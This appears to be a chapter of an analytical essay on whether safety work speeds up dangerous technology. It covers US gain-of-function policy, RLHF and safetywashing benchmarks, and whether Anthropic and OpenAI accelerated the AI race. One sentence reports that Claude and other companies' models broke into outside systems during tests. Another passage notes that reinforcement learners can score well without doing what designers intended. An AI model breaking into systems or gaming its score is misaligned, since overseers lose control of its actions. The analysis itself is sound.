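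After a series of safety lapses at the government's own laboratories in 2014, press coverage and public outcry revived the debate (Imperiale et al.). That October, the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It later exempted a few projects. The lapses hadn't involved gain-of-function research, but they were evidence that staff at leading laboratories make mistakes. Some prominent scientists agreed that the work could be dangerous and that the government should assess the risks, but opposed a pause because it could damage laboratories and careers.

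Evidence had the most influence on the next set of rules. Gryphon's study informed the recommendations of NSABB (2016), which proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small part of this research that needed extra oversight. In 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for projects expected to create or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic viruses. By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects for this review. Three received approval after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth got no funding. The rules left reviewers to judge each project and didn't settle how likely an accident was.

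Critics could see four referrals in nearly eight years as a sign that the review rules covered too little research, and supporters could see them as a sign that very little research was dangerous. In 2023, GAO recommended clearer terms so that officials would consistently identify projects that needed review. A policy issued in May 2024, and due to take effect a year later, combined the oversight of potential pandemic viruses with older rules on research that others could misuse.

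That month, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement and, in the meantime, a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH suspended projects in June 2025. No new estimate of accident risk had appeared to justify the change, and GAO didn't publish its review of the benefits and risks until early 2026. But the pandemic had made many politicians suspicious of the research, and a new administration had taken office. The decision was therefore mainly political, though a government could reasonably be more cautious after a pandemic whose origin nobody can establish.

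The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on July 20:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Experiments that aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven dangerous results, and could seriously harm society | Barred |
| Experiments that could potentially have such a result | Allowed after review by a single independent body |
| Biological research in countries of concern, or by institutions or people of concern abroad | Barred |
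| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |
| Purely computational work | Allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

The seven results include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, letting it infect new hosts, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The ban would almost certainly cover the ferret experiments and the recreation of any extinct flu strain whose release could seriously harm society.

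Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls into either of the first two categories. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work falls into neither. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Agencies and universities have until mid-January 2027 to put most of this in place. The suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

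The policy is based on the premise that there are "clear cases" in which the benefits don't outweigh the risks, but it doesn't estimate either. The premise is defensible for work that makes bird flu more transmissible, judging by Gryphon's comparison and most of the published risk estimates, though not by Fouchier's. It is harder to defend for other work that the seven results might cover. Gryphon found that adapting coronaviruses to infect laboratory animals was critical for studying the diseases and developing treatments, and such adaptation can mean enabling a virus to infect a new host. The United States Government says that it isn't prohibiting the development of essential medical products, and it instructs officials in a footnote to weigh such benefits. Much will depend on how reviewers interpret "substantial risk" and serious harm to society.

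The ban also covers only federally funded work. Institutions that get federal money for biology must report dangerous privately funded experiments but are only encouraged to stop them. Stopping all such work in the United States would take a further law, and other countries could still carry on. In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby already worried that less experienced laboratories would take up the research for the prestige. If ten laboratories do such experiments, a ban stops nine of them, and the tenth moves to a country where accidents are ten times as likely, the total risk is the same as before.

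## Whether AI safety research has sped up AI capabilities

Some critics of AI safety research fear harm from its success, rather than from an accident, as opponents of gain-of-function research do. A method that makes AI behave better may also make it more useful, attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner. This objection requires the capability spillover to outweigh the safety gained but, unlike the climber argument, doesn't require AI to be certain to fail. Most of the debate has been about one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

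### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to do whatever earns the highest score. This works well for computer games, but nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer. If the rule is poor, the system may score well without doing what its designers wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's choices instead of a rule. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system then practised to score well with the reward model. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

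e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

A team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. They hoped that communicating our real goals to AI this way would help prevent systems from pursuing the wrong ones.

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a piece of text but often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

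InstructGPT was safer in some respects. When it was supposed to use only the text it had been given, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also much more useful. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Soon afterwards, a researcher wrote in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

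In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback. It became the most successful AI product up to that time, and Microsoft and Google hurried to compete.

### Whether others would have done it anyway

Two months later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his part in RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

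He thought the effect was small because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because each extra researcher adds less than the one before. He also argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He compared holding RLHF back to opposing a better tax code so that taxes would hurt more and voters would resist new ones.

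He also thought the work had done a lot of good. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments, so they had no interest in how such training might go wrong. More ambitious safety proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. But he didn't think work on RLHF was automatically good, and he wanted researchers to show that their work addressed important failures.

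The papers themselves offer evidence on two of these claims. Imitation doesn't look nearly as good as RLHF in Ouyang and colleagues' results. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model that had only imitated the written examples, though they may have preferred it only slightly each time. The claim that others would have developed RLHF has better support. Christiano and colleagues cited ten earlier studies of learning from human ratings or rankings, and said that their algorithm took the same basic approach as one from 2012, but at a larger scale.

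Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published his defence, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that if it had been an obvious next step, some other company would have taken it. He said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. He said people had not realised how good language models already were, and he thought they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

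Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided a test. It was aggressive towards its users, and another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, Habryka said, the next best method had produced a product that wasn't commercially viable. This is weak evidence because it relies on a guess about the training, and because Sydney also searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

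Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, or 2–5%. Christiano could accept that figure, and thought releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money was going to companies aiming directly at human-level AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would mean RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks.

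These are all guesses, and they aren't all about the same thing. Someone could think RLHF research did little harm but releasing ChatGPT to the public did a lot. Christiano thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision".

### Does a small push grow?

Other critics said that estimates of a few days or weeks don't account for compounding, because a small advance now makes the next one easier and the effect years later could be much larger. They also doubted that rivals would quickly find every good idea. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. They said a small group of people who played the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for some time before laboratories made much use of it.

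With compounding alone, a one-off boost to AI capability brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. Suppose capability doubles every year and a safety method gives it a one-off boost of 5%. Capability is then 5% higher at every later date, and the absolute gap keeps growing. But the field would have gained that 5% in about 26 days without the method, so every later milestone arrives about 26 days sooner, whether it is one year away or twenty.

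The critics would be right if the method made progress permanently faster. If the rate of progress rose by 5%, a milestone ten years away would arrive nearly six months sooner. ChatGPT could have had this effect, because it drew in companies and investors who stayed. So it matters a great deal whether those investors would have come a year later anyway.

### Months now and months later

Even if safety research brings dangerous AI closer, it may still do more good than harm. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. On that view, a month of preparation just before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than a month much earlier.

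He also argues that holding back an improvement creates an "overhang", a gap between what AI could do and what people have got it to do. Progress looks slower until somebody closes the gap, and then it speeds up. Closing the gap early would therefore lose time now but regain some of it later. Critics answer that closing an overhang means making AI more capable, and that nobody can be sure of regaining the time.

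An example with invented figures shows how these disagreements can determine whether a safety method does more good than harm. Suppose a method does as much good as one extra month of preparation at today's value. It also makes AI progress 10% faster until the date when rivals would have found it themselves. If that date is 24 months away, the faster progress takes away 2.4 months of preparation. Suppose too that the rivals would have used the method only to improve their products, so the safety benefit is the same whenever they would have found it.

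| Rivals would have found the method after | Early months lost | Late months regained | Value of a late month | Net effect, in early months | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 0 | – | +0.4 | 60% |
| 24 months | 2.4 | 0 | – | −1.4 | 240% |
| 24 months | 2.4 | 1.2 | Same as an early month | −0.2 | 120% |
| 24 months | 2.4 | 1.2 | Twice an early month | +1.0 | 0% |

In the last two rows, dangerous AI arrives 1.2 months sooner than it otherwise would. The research does net harm in one row and net good in the other only because the value of a late month differs between them.

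If rivals would have shared the method with safety researchers, a short head start would shrink the benefit as well as the harm. The research would then matter less, because somebody else would have done it, but it would be no more likely to be good on balance. Habryka made a similar complaint about people who argued that RLHF was safe to work on because it wouldn't affect products much, while also saying that the work might not happen without them.

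Defenders of safety work have attempted a similar calculation for the whole field. It multiplies three numbers: the share of AI researchers who work on safety, how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities compared with somebody who is trying to, and how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety by a month. The product is the offset share. If the third number is 10, the results are:

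| A safety researcher's effect on capabilities, compared with a capability researcher's | Offset share if 1% of researchers work on safety | Offset share if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% | 10% |
| The same | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times as large | 100% | 1,000% |

The defenders choose the first row, since safety researchers aren't trying to make AI more capable. Some people in the field believe something like the bottom row about the best alignment work. They think people worried about advanced AI have had unusually good ideas about how to build it, and RLHF is their main example. One very influential method could put the average for the whole field in the second or third row, even if nearly everyone else's work had no effect on capabilities.

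### Other spillovers

RLHF is by far the best-documented case. The next most discussed is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Anthropic's researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that spot a pattern from earlier in the text and continue it. In late 2022, other researchers used a small task based on induction heads to find out what existing alternatives to the architecture behind most language models couldn't do. They then built H3, a new alternative designed to do it.

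That is a real spillover, though its size is unclear. The interpretability work supplied a test, but researchers still had to invent a design that could pass it. In early 2023, one defender of interpretability could not name a leading model that such research had made more accurate. Critics were more worried about how interpretability might affect capabilities once it worked better.

A third example is "scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) say that researchers increasingly use the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning and for making it better at mathematics. Both can make a product more useful, but it isn't obvious that either makes a powerful system safer.

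Safety work can also make AI easier to sell without making it more capable. A bank won't give its customers a chatbot that confidently makes things up. So almost any research that makes AI reliable enough to use will increase demand for it, and a safety researcher who refused to do anything commercially valuable would have to ignore many real problems.

### Reporting the side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call such spillovers "capabilities externalities" and propose that researchers measure them. A team with a new safety method would report how much it improves safety and how it affects general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images or scores in video games. The aim is to improve safety relative to general capability. More cautious researchers could look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged.

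One example is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a system meets something unfamiliar. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a researcher could raise a system's anomaly detection score by building a better classifier. But some methods improve anomaly detection without improving accuracy, and these make a system safer than gains in accuracy alone would have made it.

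They also suggest replacing broad safety goals with narrower ones. "Truthfulness", for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence justifies) and honesty. Greater accuracy makes a system more capable, so they suggest that safety researchers concentrate on calibration and honesty. They make a similar point about RLHF. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy users can amount to making it smarter.

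Some researchers argue that they need more capable systems to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can study many important safety problems without such systems, and that the rest of the AI field will build them anyway.

But a ratio can be a poor guide. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio, but the second does more good as long as a unit of capability does less than 9 times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. Supporters of a strict rule reply that researchers have strong incentives to persuade themselves their own spillovers are worth it, so a simple rule may work better than case-by-case judgment.

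InstructGPT shows a different weakness in Hendrycks and Mazeika's second step. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and removed much of it by mixing in some of the original kind of training. Eight months before ChatGPT came out, a team following the second step could truthfully have reported little or no gain on those tests, which didn't measure how many people would want to use the model.

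### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure anything other than capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

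| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving good answers in conversation, used as a test of alignment | 79% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting "jailbreak" prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31% |
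| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on those safety benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

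The figure of "half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues include GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Those researchers can compare ways of supervising the same model, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that better models get more questions right. Ren and colleagues reply that norms of comparing methods on the same model are weak, and that people soon start comparing different models.

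The lower correlations are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to almost 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related.

### Why the correlation doesn't show a spillover

These figures don't show that safety research makes AI more capable. A company that does no safety research could train four models, each with ten times as much computing power as the last. Each model would know more than the one before, so it would get more mathematics right and repeat fewer misconceptions. The two sets of scores would have a correlation of 100%.

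Something like this probably explains most of the high figures. Scores on the conversation benchmark had an 80% correlation with the computing power used in training, about the same as with capability. Comparing across models has the same problem as comparing seat belt use and road deaths across states, where icy roads could affect both. To measure a spillover, researchers need to apply a safety method to a copy of a model and compare the copy with the original, as the InstructGPT team did.

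A low correlation doesn't rule out a spillover either. A technique for resisting jailbreaks might not make a model more capable, but it might make a company willing to release the model six months earlier.

The study also suggests that some safety work has a small direct effect. If larger models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, a researcher who teaches today's models to avoid them has gained only a little time. The harm from even a modest speed-up in capabilities could then exceed the benefit. The case for work on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or dangerous knowledge is stronger, since those problems seemed to get worse as models improved.

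### When a safety instruction backfired in Japanese

Training meant to make AI behave better can also make it behave worse. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew changes to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because they had made it agree with users too readily. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) mentions that episode and reports a stranger reversal, which it calls "alignment backfire".

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, ran simulations in which ten AI characters share a residential facility under an authority figure who becomes increasingly coercive, including sexually. Between runs, he varied how many of the characters, from none to all ten, got an extra instruction to refuse to take part in abuse and to protect the vulnerable. He scored each group on a "collective pathology index", which rises with private thoughts and sexual language and falls with protective language.

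In 150 runs with Meta's Llama 3.3 model, the instruction had opposite effects in English and Japanese. When the number of characters with the instruction rose from none to all ten, the average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui's explanation is that about 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, which kept the peace without confronting anyone. In English, more of them defended a particular person or suggested a way to stop what was happening.

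The Japanese result is a paradoxical effect in Bavli's sense only if the index is a good measure of the harm the instruction targets, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. The instruction made Japanese characters use more protective language, which lowers the index, so the rise must have come from more private thoughts or more sexual words. Fukui counted both with automatic text searches, which can't easily distinguish a character who describes a sexual demand to reject it from one who complies.

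Judged by refusals alone, the instruction would seem to have worked in Japanese. When the authority figure demanded intimacy, 74% of the Japanese characters with the instruction refused, compared with 37% of the English ones. When he later tried to silence the group, the Japanese refusal rate was 74% if everyone had the instruction and 52% if nobody did.

Fukui also found no reversal in the two other models he tried, GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. In both, the index in Japanese fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The first study was exploratory, and Fukui says he hadn't predicted a reversal. In a further study of Llama in 16 languages, the instruction reduced the index in eight. In the other eight, including French, Chinese and Arabic, the instruction had no clear effect or increased the index.

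Fukui draws much broader conclusions, comparing AI alignment to medical treatment that makes patients ill. He supports the comparison by citing Peltzman as finding that compulsory seat belt laws made people drive more aggressively. But Peltzman studied rules about the safety equipment cars must have, not laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

Even if the Japanese reversal is real, it is weak evidence about AI safety as a field. Fukui tested a paragraph of instructions added to finished models, not the training that companies use to make models safe, and he didn't measure capability or the pace of AI development. The result does give developers a reason to test safeguards in every language their customers use. The reversal may have happened because the characters spoke Japanese but their safety instruction was in English. Fukui didn't run the experiment with the same instruction in Japanese.

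## Whether safety-minded AI companies have sped up the race

Worry about AI may also have sped up its development by inspiring new AI companies. Critics say that people who feared powerful AI founded and funded companies to build it carefully, and that their success pushed everyone to go faster. Showing that these companies raced isn't enough to prove that the worry did more harm than good, because without them others might have built dangerous AI just as soon and less carefully.

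### What the founders said

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research group. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could harm it. It hoped to become a leading institution that would "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". In the original text, which Conn (2015) reproduces in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

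OpenAI initially planned to work openly rather than race. It encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents. Donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years. By 2019, it had decided that it needed billions for computing power and staff, and it created a company that could pay investors a limited return.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, former employees told Nolan (2026) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

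Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" when it announced its first $124 million in funding. The lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk. But capability was part of the plan from the start, since Dario Amodei said in the same announcement that the goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable" systems.

The first part of the charge is therefore well supported for Anthropic. It is partly true of OpenAI, whose founders also wanted to share the benefits of AI widely.

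### Why a careful company would want to be in front

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers without access to such models would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic admitted that needing large models creates a difficult trade-off, because safety-motivated research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

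Another argument concerns who would lead AI development if safety-minded companies did not. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

Dario Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed and rivals have to match its standards. In an October 2026 reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said this works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier.

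Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objects that the 2023 document doesn't discuss how the company's actions would affect other laboratories, or the strong incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and staff would have. The "coming regardless" argument has a related weakness, because every company that accepts it and starts building makes it truer for the next one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the company's reasoning in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If several companies believe this about one another, they can all end up racing even if none of them wants to.

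### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

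The signers have little else in common. They include Nate Soares, who leads an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the organisation behind the statement.

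The list of signers shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but most of them have no special knowledge of how its rivals make decisions, and a few run technology companies themselves. The statement also makes a narrower claim than that Anthropic has done more harm than good, so a person could agree with all of it and still think that the race would be worse without Anthropic.

The most concrete charge concerns commitments to pause. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

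Amodei had already defended the change in October, telling the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company needed flexibility. The uneven-adoption argument described earlier gives this defense some support, since a careful company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a reckless one. But a company that will pause only if its rivals do has given up one of the main things that made it different from them.

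After the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. The spokesperson defended the company in general terms and did not answer each charge.

### Signs of acceleration

The race sped up most visibly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic hadn't caused that acceleration, and that Google's reaction might matter ten times as much as anything else.

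Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This delayed the chatbot race by less than a year, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. That supports Anthropic's view that one company achieves little by holding back. It also supports critics who say safety-minded companies have sped up the race, because OpenAI's founding aims included safety too.

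Anthropic later became less reluctant to lead. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, some supporters complained that they had expected it not to push the frontier, while others replied that it had never promised this. In 2026, one of Calvin's complaints concerned Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better.

Staff who change companies take knowledge with them. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported that Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI. Anthropic says members of its founding team worked out in 2019 how predictably AI improves with more computing power and data, and led the effort to train GPT-3. That work may have contributed more to AI progress than anything Anthropic did in its first years, although they did it at OpenAI and others might soon have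 done the same. After they left, two companies had that experience instead of one. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spreading the same resources over more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second large funding round, which it said would pay for infrastructure to study the safety of large models. Its share offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion. This money sped up AI only to the extent that it would otherwise have been invested outside AI development. If nine-tenths of the $81 billion would have gone to other AI developers, Anthropic added about $8 billion to the field. If half would have, it added about $40 billion.

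Anthropic's own figures suggest that its research is speeding up. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be smaller, because people still spend time supervising Claude's share, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest. Anthropic based the 26% estimate on ratings by its own models. Amodei told Calvin that using Claude this way was ordinary business. If so, rivals are probably doing it too, and Anthropic's figure can't show how much Anthropic has sped up the whole field.

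### Signs of benefit

Anthropic's rivals have adopted safety practices similar to its own. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order suggests that Anthropic had some influence. But the organisation now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was also promoting such policies, and governments were pressing companies to adopt them.

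Companies have also moved together to loosen restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the same report, so it isn't separate evidence.

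The index also shows that good practice has spread unevenly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers build in their own safety controls. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was one of OpenAI's first two chairs, so a founder's concern about AI doesn't guarantee a careful company. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement, but the index still gives credit to companies he criticises. It ranks OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because of its work with outside testers.

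In autumn 2026 both companies opened up further to outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November) that it had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

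This is consistent with a race to the top, but also with both companies responding to the same pressure. That summer, Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models. OpenAI may also have started negotiating before Anthropic's announcement, since agreements with four organisations may take more than a month to reach.

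Amodei's reply to Calvin lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and adding strong safeguards against biological weapons. These decisions are good evidence that the company cares about safety, but weaker evidence of a race to the top, which requires rivals to change what they do.

Anthropic's effect on the law is also mixed. It opposed one California AI safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed a weaker one, SB 53, which became law. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 when this was politically risky. Anthropic also shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and the press obtained the draft in October 2026. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's published proposals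 into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Safety-minded leaders could also help to end the race. In 2026, Amodei and more than 1,000 other AI workers called for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Nearly half of those who had signed by late July worked at Anthropic. Governments may take such a call more seriously when it comes from people who would lose money in a slowdown, but signing is easy, and the companies have kept developing frontier AI in the meantime.

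### One history and several alternatives

Researchers cannot compare the AI industry with one that lacks OpenAI and Anthropic, the way they could compare American states with and without seat belt laws. They also can't use any large developer as an unaffected comparison, because each one reacts to the others.

If the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful and left the race with one fewer competitor. They might instead have made it faster, or lost the same arguments about safety and had less influence on the public debate. If they had gone to universities, some of the people and money that Anthropic attracted might have gone to Google or xAI. All of these outcomes are plausible, and they lead to different conclusions about whether Anthropic has made the world safer.

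Even if we knew how much faster AI had moved, we would need to know how much that mattered. If OpenAI's safety work lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and each month by which OpenAI hastened dangerous AI raised it by half a point, the break-even point would be two months. Christiano's guess of one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT is well below that, and most of Habryka's range of 8 to 16 weeks is above it. If the safety work lowered the chance by two points instead, the break-even point would be four months, which is above even Habryka's highest guess.

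Better records could rule out some of these possibilities:

| Question | Useful records | What would count against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Did its releases make rivals hurry? | Rivals' dated launch plans, budgets and chip orders | Rivals brought launches forward or spent more soon afterwards |
| Did it bring new money into AI? | Investors' notes on what else they considered | Investors would have put the money into something other than AI |
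| Did it bring new people into AI development? | Job offers that its staff turned down | Many would otherwise have worked outside the leading AI companies |
| Did rivals copy its safety measures? | Dated drafts and minutes of meetings | Rivals had already planned the same measures |

Investigators could also compare how rivals responded to strong models from companies with different reputations for safety. If Google reacted the same way to similar releases from Meta and Anthropic, a reputation for safety makes no difference to how much a release speeds up the race. Anthropic's effect on the race would then depend on whether it added to the number of strong competitors. But there have been few major releases, and companies often time them to upstage one another, so this comparison would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

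The same records would be less useful for deciding what Anthropic should do next. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and if it closed, many of them would probably take their knowledge to its rivals.
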